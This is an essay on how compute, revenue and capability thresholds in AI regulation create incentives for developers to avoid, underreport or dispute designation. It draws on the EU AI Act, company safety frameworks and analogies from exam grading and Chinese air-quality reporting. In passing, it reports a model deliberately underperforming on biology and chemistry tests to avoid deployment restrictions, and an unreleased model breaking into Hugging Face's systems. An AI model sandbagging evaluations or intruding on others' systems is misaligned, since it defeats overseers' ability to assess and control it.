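Growth makes lasting bunching unlikely among the leading companies. Even if growth is only fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, their best size would cross the 22% band in about seven and a half weeks, a week longer than at fivefold growth.

The companies near 10^25 FLOP in early 2024 soon trained models with more compute. xAI went from roughly 9 × 10^24 FLOP in March 2024 to 3 × 10^25 in August and 4.6 × 10^26 the following February, passing both the EU's upper threshold and California's within a year. The Chinese company Zhipu AI tripled its training compute between January and August 2024, starting from about 1.2 × 10^25. Mistral, which has particular reason to care about EU law because it is based in France, released a model at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in February 2024 and one at about 2.1 × 10^25 in July, weeks after the EU adopted the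 Act. None of the three companies seems to have treated 10^25 as a limit, though these figures are all rough estimates and the duties were still a year away.

A company whose training compute grows by only 50% a year would take about half a year to cross the same band. The companies near a fixed threshold also change as the frontier moves away from it. In 2023, 10^25 FLOP was about half of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4, then one of the best models. It is now about a fiftieth of what xAI used for Grok 4. The developers deciding whether to cross the threshold are increasingly those behind the frontier, so bunching may well increase over time even if the threshold's duties stay the same.

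### Smaller models for other reasons

Even a clear trend towards smaller models wouldn't prove that developers were avoiding regulation. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the policy writer Dean Ball points out that compute is a cost, which developers would cut even if there were no rules. He wrote in 2024 that Cohere had released a model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. A compute threshold gives developers another reason to cut compute, whereas the size thresholds in US banking law discourage growth that banks generally want.

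Frontier developers, though, have mostly used greater efficiency to build better models, and their training compute has kept growing. Ball's argument applies better to companies with tight budgets. Those companies are also the most likely to stop at a threshold to avoid regulation, so the two motives are hardest to tell apart in their case.

Researchers could distinguish avoidance from cost-cutting by checking where models fall relative to the threshold. A developer that only wants to save money has no reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP rather than at 7 × 10^24 or 1.3 × 10^25. Cost-cutting would make models smaller across the whole range, while avoidance would move them from just above the threshold to just below it. For a single model, a planning document showing that the developer cut its training data after a lawyer mentioned the AI Act would be better evidence of avoidance than the final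 FLOP count.

Ball concludes that governments should stop using compute thresholds to trigger regulation, except perhaps for simple reporting at the frontier. If they kept raising the threshold, it would cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they left it unchanged, it would eventually cover much of the industry.

### Revenue thresholds

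Some investors prefer thresholds based on revenue. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), writing for the venture capital firm a16z, make this case in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They argue that a start-up may spend tens of millions of dollars on a model before it earns anything, so a rule based on compute or training costs can burden a company that has no compliance staff. A company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors.

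They also argue that it is increasingly hard to say how much a model cost to train, or who paid for it. If one company spends $10 million refining a model on which another had already spent $40 million, a regulator could put the cost of the result at $10 million or $50 million. By their estimate, up to 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run, in experiments and failed attempts. Training cost is therefore much harder to count than revenue. A rule could reasonably include or exclude the spending before the final run, and the choice might decide whether a start-up was covered.

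a16z invests in start-ups, which would benefit from a high revenue threshold. Appenzeller and Perault reject a Colorado proposal to start some duties at $5 million because it would cover many young companies. They are more comfortable with a Texas proposal of $100 billion, and also suggest borrowing a $550 billion cutoff from a bill in Congress about competition among online platforms. A revenue threshold of $100 billion would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, although their models were among the most capable in the world.

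Their argument is convincing about ability to pay, but a developer's revenue is a very weak indicator of what its models can do. California and New York use revenue only to gauge ability to pay, when deciding how many duties fall on a developer that already has a model above 10^26 FLOP.

A developer with revenue close to $500 million might stay under the threshold in California's SB 53 by starting a large contract in January instead of December, because the law counts gross revenue by calendar year. The contract would then count towards the next year's revenue. The developer might also sell through a cloud company that bills the customers and passes on a share, if accounting rules let it record only that share as revenue. Splitting the business in two wouldn't work, because SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates.

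No statistical test could detect this kind of avoidance at present. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law, and the five it names (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) have revenues far above $500 million. Anyone looking for it would have to examine individual companies' accounts, especially for sales moved from one year to the next.

### How many models will be above the thresholds

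The number of models above each threshold is growing fast. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. They forecast 103 to 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP. It counts only notable models, such as those that are widely used or very expensive to train, and treats all versions based on the same main training run as one model.

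| Scenario | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and more companies compete | About 80 | 528 |

The scenarios differ by a factor of eight or nine, mostly because nobody knows how much companies will invest or how many will train models near the frontier. Even in the conservative scenario, a regulator would have dozens of models to oversee by 2030. If each were a separate product with its own evaluations and incident reports, an office set up to supervise a handful of developers would struggle. Closer scrutiny might then become less of a burden for each developer, as it probably did for large Spanish taxpayers.

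The forecasts also suggest that a proper test for bunching might become possible by the end of 2028. Subtracting Kumar and Manning's figures for 10^26 from those for 10^25 leaves roughly 60 to 160 models between the two by then. About 46 would be enough to detect the pile in the worked example, if researchers could get the developers' own compute figures.

### The dispute over the EU's figure

Several governments, including France and Germany, and some researchers want the EU to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold because so many models are about to cross it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) names the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the experts who supported both a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the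 question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but gave lower priority to the criteria for designating models as posing systemic risk. A higher compute threshold would make those criteria more important, because the Commission would need a basis other than compute to designate dangerous models below it. By April, Bertuzzi was describing the question as an early test of whether the EU could keep up with the market without making its rules unpredictable.

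Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would probably reduce bunching for a while. Epoch AI's list had far fewer models near 10^26 than near 10^25, and the companies that train them have more to lose by staying below the threshold. But 23 of the 25 models with a compute estimate would no longer have been presumed to pose systemic risk. At recent growth rates, 10^26 would also be as far behind the frontier as 10^25 is now within a year and a half, and developers behind the frontier would again be deciding whether to cross the threshold.

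A threshold could instead move automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning found that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. It would also be harder to stay just below such a threshold, because a developer halfway through training couldn't be sure where it would be at the end. However, a developer could avoid the duties by postponing a model's release, without making the model any smaller. If the threshold rose fivefold a year, a finished model 22% above it would fall below it in six and a half weeks. A rule that fixed each model's status on the day its training ended would prevent this.

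## Capability thresholds: when the developer measures itself

A developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold has to train a smaller model or misreport how much compute it used. Under a capability threshold it may not need to do either, because it runs and interprets the tests itself and can end up below the threshold with the same model it would have built anyway. Reported scores may therefore cluster just below the threshold even if the models' actual capabilities don't.

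### From test scores to a designation

OpenAI has to make many judgements to get from tests of a model's hacking ability to a designation. Its Preparedness Framework sets two safety thresholds for each kind of danger. OpenAI calls a capability High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a coding model, defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

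No test measures that directly. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm, concluded that they all required the same three skills, and chose a test with a cut-off for each skill. A model must pass all three to count as High, but passing isn't sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results along with other evidence. The group only makes recommendations, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

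GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three cut-offs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had done just as well on professional-level hacking puzzles. In simulated networks, the newer model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios and the older one in 8. OpenAI measures consistency with a test on web applications, and says the older model lacked the consistency required for High. The newer model scored 90% on that test and the older one 87%.

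The amount of testing also affects the result. A model passes one of the network scenarios if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time with 16 attempts but only 19% with four. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that test results are a lower bound on what a model can do.

Accidents can also lower a score. While the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began answering after only a few seconds of reasoning. On the affected tests, it did worse than an older model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about biology or chemistry, and in some cases its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A threshold could therefore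 distort test results without anyone at the company intending it.

### When more testing stops paying

A simple model shows how the cost of crossing affects the amount of testing. Suppose a developer thinks its AI model has a probability p of being over the threshold. If it is, each week of testing has an even chance of revealing this. After w weeks, the probability of having missed a real crossing is m = 2^(−w). Each week costs c. Finding the crossing costs F, as in the earlier example, and missing it costs M on average, through later accidents, lawsuits, fines or the embarrassment of someone else finding it. The developer's expected cost is

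c·w + p·[(1 − m)·F + m·M]

More testing pays until the expected saving from another week falls to c. At that point the share of real crossings that the developer misses is

m = c / (0.69·p·(M − F))

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If the formula gives 1 or more, no testing pays. This always happens when F is at least as large as M, because the developer would then rather not know.

In the following example, testing costs $500,000 a week, the probability of a crossing is one half, and M is $20 million. All the amounts are invented.

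| Cost of finding a crossing (F) | Testing that pays | Real crossings missed |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 3.6 weeks | 8% |
| $8 million | 3.1 weeks | 12% |
| $16 million | 1.5 weeks | 36% |
| $20 million | None | All |

Lowering F helps most when it is close to M. Cutting F from $16 million to $8 million reduces missed crossings by two-thirds, while a further cut to $2 million reduces them by only another third. If M were $200 million, the developer would miss fewer than 1% of crossings whether F was $2 million or $8 million. But M includes only costs the developer expects to bear itself. An attack that harms millions of people adds little to M if nobody can trace it to the model.

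The developer could instead choose precautionary designation, which costs F for certain but avoids M. When F is $8 million, testing is cheaper, because the best testing plan costs about $6.2 million on average. When F is $2 million, the best testing plan costs about $3.5 million, so precaution is cheaper. In this example, the two options cost the same when F is just under $5 million. Developers are therefore likely to designate models early when safeguards are cheap, and to argue about test results when safeguards are expensive.

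Economists have studied similar choices by sellers who can investigate what they are selling. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) considered testing and disclosure together in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that sellers who may stay silent have too much incentive to investigate, since they can advertise good news and hide bad news, so it is desirable to make them disclose what they learn. However, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome if owners know more than buyers before they investigate.

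AI developers are in that position, because they have seen how the previous model scored and how the new one behaved during training. A developer with private reasons to expect a bad result has the most to gain from not confirming it. A duty that applies only once the developer has found a dangerous capability strengthens that incentive, because the developer can avoid the duty by not looking.

Sellers also influence what a test can reveal. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the tests. A statement that a model "does not reach High" is a pass/fail result, so it doesn't show how far below the threshold the model fell.

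### Teachers who graded their own schools' exams

The clearest evidence on scores that depend on judgment comes from New York's high school exit exams, the Regents. In the years studied, students generally needed 65 points out of 100 in five subjects to graduate, although 55 was at first enough for the lowest diploma. Teachers graded the exams, including the essays, at their own schools. Only graders had the table that converted marks into final scores, so students couldn't aim for exactly 65.

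In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to New York City's test scores, as the bunching estimator does for incomes. They found too few exams just below the cut-offs and too many at or just above them. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or nearly 6% of all exams. The city's tests for younger children, which the state graded centrally, showed no such pattern.

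State rules had required schools to grade maths and science exams a second time if the first score was between 60 and 64. In 2011, after newspapers reported the odd distribution of scores, the state banned re-scoring. Some schools then joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools graded the exams at central sites, and by June 2013 all the city's schools used this system. The table shows the share of scores just below 65 that teachers raised.

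| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, old rules | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, no re-scoring | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central grading in pilot schools only | 0.4% (not statistically significant) | 12% |
| 2013, central grading everywhere | None detectable | None detectable |

The ban removed most of the manipulation, and central grading removed the rest. Dee and colleagues point out that no school had central grading without the ban, so they can't say whether central grading would have been enough by itself. The bad publicity may have helped too.

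The teachers don't seem to have raised scores for their own benefit. In an experiment that tied staff bonuses partly to exam results, schools that could earn the bonus raised 41% of marginal scores, and the comparison schools raised 44%. Pressure from official school ratings made no difference either. Dee and colleagues think teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. Manipulation at 55 points declined as that score stopped counting towards a diploma, which fits this explanation.

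Employees who test an AI model may likewise interpret a borderline result generously, even without a bonus, if they know the colleagues whose launch depends on it. They would have less reason to do so if F were smaller, and outside testers would have less reason even if F stayed the same.

A raised score made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma. Dee and colleagues suggest that some students moved on without learning the basics.

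### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

Chinese cities used to report their own air quality to the central government. When it assessed local officials, the government counted "blue-sky days", on which the pollution index was below 100. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, examined daily data from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. In about half of the cities, the distribution of readings for PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) had a sharp break at the cut-off. There was no such break for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom kept a day from counting as blue-sky.

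Suspicious readings were more common on clear days with little wind, when a false figure would be hard to notice. Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive because they had no independent measurements for most cities. Officials could also reduce pollution for a day by closing factories or banning cars, though Ghanem and Zhang argue this wouldn't create such a sharp break.

From 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitoring received no points for air quality if fewer than 30% of its days were blue-sky days, and 20 points if more than 85% were. Between those limits the score rose in proportion, so each extra blue-sky day added only about a tenth of a point. Because each day was still judged pass or fail, gradual consequences may not stop misreporting when the total is a count of pass/fail judgements. However, the data include years before this formula, and officials had other reasons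 to want a clean record, such as promotion.

Measurements improved after 2012, when stations began sending readings to the central government in real time. Before that, local environmental bureaus collected the data and passed them on. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities. As soon as a city switched to real-time reporting, its reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about a third of the average level after the switch. The instruments measuring PM10 were the same as before, and satellite readings didn't change.

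An error that large can't come only from days that narrowly missed the cut-off. A city that understated its pollution every day could have had a smooth distribution with no bunching. An AI developer that always tested lightly would be just as hard to detect from its scores.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

In two prominent cases in 2025, AI companies chose the stricter class for their borderline models. If they had behaved like the teachers or the cities, they would have tended to rate such models just below the threshold.

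Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The policy requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a threshold, and also for one that Anthropic hasn't yet shown to be far enough below it. This second condition reverses the incentive in the testing model to avoid designation by testing too little. A developer that tests too little can't show that its model is far enough below the threshold, so it must apply the stronger safeguards. This works only if the company applies its own rule honestly.

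In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the first time the company had used that level. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company hadn't determined whether Claude Opus 4 crossed this threshold. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had seen. Anthropic kept the right to remove the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

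OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and its test results were mixed. The model answered four of ten very hard biology questions selected by SecureBio, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. But it did no better than earlier models on a set of virology problems, and it scored below the median expert at correcting errors in laboratory instructions. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could have cited those results.

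OpenAI explained that earlier models had already been close to the High threshold. Each improvement looked minor by itself, but several together could take a model over it. A company that compared each model only with the one before might never notice that one had crossed the threshold.

Google DeepMind deals with the same problem by setting an alert level for its tests somewhat below each critical capability level. When a model reaches the alert level, the company is prompted to plan its response before the danger is established.

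### Were the safeguards already built?

Anthropic chose Opus 4's safeguards before it knew the model's test results. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that they were needed. It wanted to have them ready early and to learn from using them. It had already paid outsiders to look for weaknesses in the new filters by testing them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

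By May, Anthropic had therefore already paid most of the development cost. The filters, which block a narrow range of dangerous information, added "only moderate compute overhead", according to Anthropic. More than 100 security controls protected the model's parameters against theft, and some would have been useful anyway. This fits the prediction that developers designate early when F is small. Anthropic left Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, at the lower level because its test results hadn't come close to the threshold. This also limited the expense.

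Reuse also made OpenAI's biology safeguards cheaper. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking the same precautionary treatment as ChatGPT agent, and later models in the GPT-5 series used the same protections. Once a company has such a system running, designating another model probably adds little cost.

By contrast, Anthropic's policy required it to establish that Opus 4 didn't need safeguards at the next level up, ASL-4, and it concluded that the model didn't. That may well have been correct, since the model's status was uncertain even at the lower threshold. But we can't tell from one decision what Anthropic would have done if ASL-4 had been the uncertain case.

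A company can also change its rules while a model is approaching a threshold. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of weakening an earlier commitment. One commenter agreed that the commitment had changed but asked whether releasing Opus 4 had technically broken it, since Anthropic had only treated the model as if it were over the threshold.

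### Cybersecurity and the costlier tier

OpenAI took longer to designate a model as High in cybersecurity. In November 2025 it placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below the threshold but expected models to cross it soon. The *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* described GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable at cybersecurity but still below High. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

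The safeguards for that release had taken months of work across the company. They included identity checks for people who often need advanced hacking features, and a system that monitors for suspicious use. OpenAI may have used the warning from earlier models to prepare in time, as its framework intends. Or it may have been slow to conclude that a model had crossed the threshold until the safeguards were ready. The jump from 8 to 12 successful network scenarios supports the first explanation.

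Outside test results also count against simple avoidance. In tests run by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than the older GPT-5.2-Thinking in any of three categories, though the two models used different software during the tests. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in a harder set of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI applied the stricter class because of its own, more worrying results. If it had simply been avoiding that class, its tests should have been more reassuring than Irregular's.

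The Critical threshold was a harder test of OpenAI's willingness to designate its own models. OpenAI says a model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI had announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model, Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) said that the model met the threshold.

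This designation came with stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also limited the strongest hacking features to a small group of trusted testers, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. In August it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause doesn't show the effect of the designation alone, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

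OpenAI thus announced that it had crossed a threshold when it could expect the consequences to be burdensome, which is better evidence against simple avoidance than the less burdensome decisions of 2025. However, the company also had some control over those consequences, and a developer with such control has less need to adjust its score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. The company began rewriting the framework just as its models approached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

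When a developer announces a Critical capability, customers also learn that the model is unusually powerful. OpenAI promised to release Astra to paying users within days, so the designation restricted the product but did not keep it off the market. If OpenAI gained more from the publicity than it lost from the restrictions, it had no reason to hide the result.

### The crossings nobody reports

These cases show that two leading companies have sometimes chosen the stricter class when the evidence allowed them to avoid it. They can't show how often companies do the opposite. Developers report precautionary designations publicly, but one that tests lightly and finds nothing publishes a system card much like one for a safe model.

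Greenstone and colleagues could expose underreporting in China because the monitoring stations kept measuring after local officials lost control of the data. The equivalent for AI models would be a second set of testers who could examine the same model for as long as they thought necessary. Outside testing so far has been much more limited. In the hands-on part of SecureBio's review of ChatGPT agent, two virologists spent about ten hours with the model.

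## Disputing the designation

A developer whose model has crossed a threshold can still argue that the stricter duties shouldn't apply to it. This requires paying lawyers but, unlike training a smaller model, leaves the product unchanged. In the earlier worked example, where L was $200 million, a developer whose best model size is 50% above the threshold would lose about $33 million by staying just below it. It wouldn't do that to avoid duties costing $8 million, but it might well spend $1 million on a dispute.

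### When a dispute pays

Let p be the chance of winning, F the cost of the duties, and D the cost of the dispute, including legal fees and any damage to the developer's reputation. If delay has no value, a dispute pays when

p·F > D

A large jump in duties makes weak cases worth bringing. If F is $8 million and D is $1 million, the developer needs a better than 12.5% chance of winning for a dispute to be worthwhile. If F falls to $2 million, it needs more than 50%, and if F is below $1 million, even a certain win isn't worth the cost.

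A developer can also gain from a dispute it is sure to lose, if the dispute delays its duties. Suppose the $8 million consists of $4 million a year for a model that stays on sale for two years, and the dispute takes eight months. If the duties are on hold during the dispute, the developer saves about $2.7 million even if it loses, which is more than the $1 million it spent. If the duties apply throughout, it has to win to save anything, and then it saves only the remaining $5.3 million. The table shows how likely a win must be for the dispute to be worth its cost.

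| Cost of the duties | Duties on hold during the dispute | Duties apply during the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million a year | None | 19% |
| $1 million a year | 25% | 75% |

The value of delay depends on whether the cost is one-time or recurring. If the $8 million were a one-time expense, such as setting up a testing team, a developer that lost its dispute would still have to pay it, only later. At 10% interest, an eight-month delay would be worth about $0.5 million, so a developer with no chance of winning would lose money by disputing the designation.

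### The EU's procedure for AI models

Crossing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Under *Article 52* of the amended AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. These arguments must be about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission finds them insufficient, it must reject them, and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision and does not suspend the developer's duties until it is made, so they appear to apply in the meantime.

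Because a company can estimate its training compute in advance, it often has to notify the Commission, and argue its case, before anyone can test the finished model. It could submit forecasts or results from earlier models, but those are weaker evidence. It would also have to argue that the model is less capable than its size suggests, which probably contradicts what it tells customers.

Developers behind the frontier have the best arguments against designation. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the designated class as the most advanced models at a given time, plus any with an equivalent impact. A developer whose model was trained with just over 10^25 FLOP can now reasonably say that the model is far from the frontier, and more developers will have a plausible case the longer the threshold stays unchanged.

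The Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the class, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. No presumption applies below the threshold, so the Commission must make the case itself. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute among the criteria. Others include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*.

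A developer whose model the Commission has designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The developer must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. Frontier training compute roughly doubles in six months at recent growth rates, so a developer might soon be able to argue that other models have overtaken its own. Article 52 gives no similar right to developers whose models are in the class because of the compute presumption.

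### No known disputes so far

There is no public sign that any developer has contested its model's classification. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that the AI Office has held technical discussions with developers since August 2025, but mentions no disputes. The Commission's announcement that enforcement was starting, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions none either.

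Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but it doesn't appear to have done so by December 2026. The AI Office must have a working list, though. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions when the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Outsiders have to guess which models are in the class. For example, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) inferred from the size of OpenAI's Luna and Sol models and their position at the frontier that they belong in it.

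Without a list, a successful challenge could go unnoticed, because developers submit their arguments to the Commission privately. There may also be no known disputes because enforcement began so recently. In March 2026, an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). A company that expects no fine has little reason to pay for a dispute. Older designation regimes offer more evidence about disputes.

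### MetLife and GE Capital

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress let a group of federal regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, designate financial companies whose failure could threaten the economy. Designated companies come under Federal Reserve supervision and face stricter rules on matters such as capital. The council screens companies with several numerical measures and then weighs ten factors listed in the law, so no single threshold decides whether a company is designated.

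MetLife, an insurer, learned in July 2013 that it was under review. Its representatives met the council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. The council voted 9 to 1 to designate it in December 2014, and MetLife sued. Fifteen months later, a federal judge rescinded the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016).

The council had promised in its published guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. It didn't do this for MetLife, and denied that it had changed its approach. It had also said that it would look for severe damage to the wider economy, but it only added up how much money others had at stake, without estimating how much they would lose. For instance, it refused to deduct $48.7 billion of collateral. It also declined to consider what designation would cost MetLife, which the company claimed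 would be billions of dollars.

Collyer could overturn the decision only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", a test that favours the government. The council had reasoned badly, so MetLife won without having to prove that it was safe. It lost its more technical argument that it wasn't eligible for designation because so much of its business was abroad. A law professor quoted in American Banker's *Damning Ruling Against FSOC Could Cripple Council* thought the council could designate MetLife again with a better explanation. The government appealed instead, according to Morgan Lewis (2016), and dropped the appeal in 2018 under a new administration.

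The Treasury secretary, Jack Lew, objected that the council's job was to deal with very unlikely events, and that waiting until a threat was likely would invite the next crisis. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if it had to show that a model would probably cause a catastrophe. The EU's presumption avoids this difficulty for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, because the developer has to show that its model is safe enough.

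Two other insurers, AIG and Prudential, were designated but didn't go to court, according to Business Insurance (2016). If designation cost billions, the simple formula predicts that all three would sue, since even a 2% chance of saving $1 billion is worth $20 million. AIG and Prudential may have expected lower costs, or not wanted to antagonise their future supervisor. The Federal Reserve also hadn't yet written the detailed standards for insurers, so nobody knew how large F would be.

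GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, sold much of its business, and the council released it from designation in 2016 without a lawsuit. General Electric also had commercial reasons to leave finance, so designation may not have been the main cause of the sales. But to the extent that it was, the company escaped the duties by becoming less of a risk. An AI developer can't do quite the same, because it can't reduce the compute it has already used to train a model. It could withdraw the model or, if the Commission had designated the model for its reach, limit who can use it.

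### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, including protecting consumers and combating illegal content. The Commission designated Zalando, an online fashion shop, as one of these platforms in April 2023, based on a count of more than 83 million users. Zalando said the correct count was about 30 million.

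The figures differed because Zalando counted only the people it estimated had seen other sellers' offers, while the Commission counted everyone. Zalando sells its own goods and also lets other companies sell on its site, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the law. It based its estimate on the other sellers' share of sales. But its product pages looked the same whoever the seller was, and it couldn't tell which visitors had seen which offers. The EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could therefore count everyone, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025). Gazette.ie's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* reports that Zalando said it would appeal.

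Zalando raised a real question about what the law measured, but it lost largely because it had no records to support its answer. A similar dispute could arise over training compute, since developers also use computing power for failed experiments and for running finished models. If a developer can't separate these uses from the compute that counts, a regulator might count all of it. The ruling gives companies near a threshold a reason to keep detailed records.

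Amazon also challenged its designation under this law, mainly by arguing that the rules violated its rights, and lost in November 2025. Early in the case it won a temporary exemption from the duty to publish an archive of its advertisements, but a higher court ended the exemption after six months.

### ByteDance and Apple against the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act has the procedure closest to the AI Act's. It puts duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services connect businesses with customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds for financial size, number of users and how long it has had that many users, but the company can submit arguments against the presumption.

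ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, met the thresholds but argued that it was a challenger to Meta and Google, not an entrenched power. It also pointed out that most of its market value came from China and that many TikTok users also used its rivals. The General Court rejected these arguments in July 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024). It found that TikTok had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook and that ByteDance hadn't substantiated its arguments enough to call the presumption into question. The Court also found some errors in the Commission's assessment, but they didn't change the outcome. Such errors might have mattered more under the more demanding US test of the council's reasoning.

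ByteDance appealed again. On 15 October 2026 an Advocate General, an adviser to the EU's highest court, proposed dismissing the parts of the appeal that the court had asked about. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, the adviser would require a company to cast doubt on the presumption with a "high degree of plausibility" and to submit all its evidence with its notification. Schrepel, a critic of the law, notes that in ordinary EU competition cases the authority has to prove its case and companies can add evidence later. The court hasn't ruled yet. Judges interpreting the AI Act may borrow the adviser's standard because that Act also refers to exceptions and substantiated arguments, though it lacks the Digital Markets Act's requirement that arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

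Apple had more success with iMessage, its messaging service. In September 2023, the Commission opened an investigation into Apple's arguments against designating iMessage, on the same day that it designated Apple for other services. European Commission records show that it questioned Apple and other companies and decided five months later not to designate the service. A company can therefore overcome a presumption of this kind without going to court.

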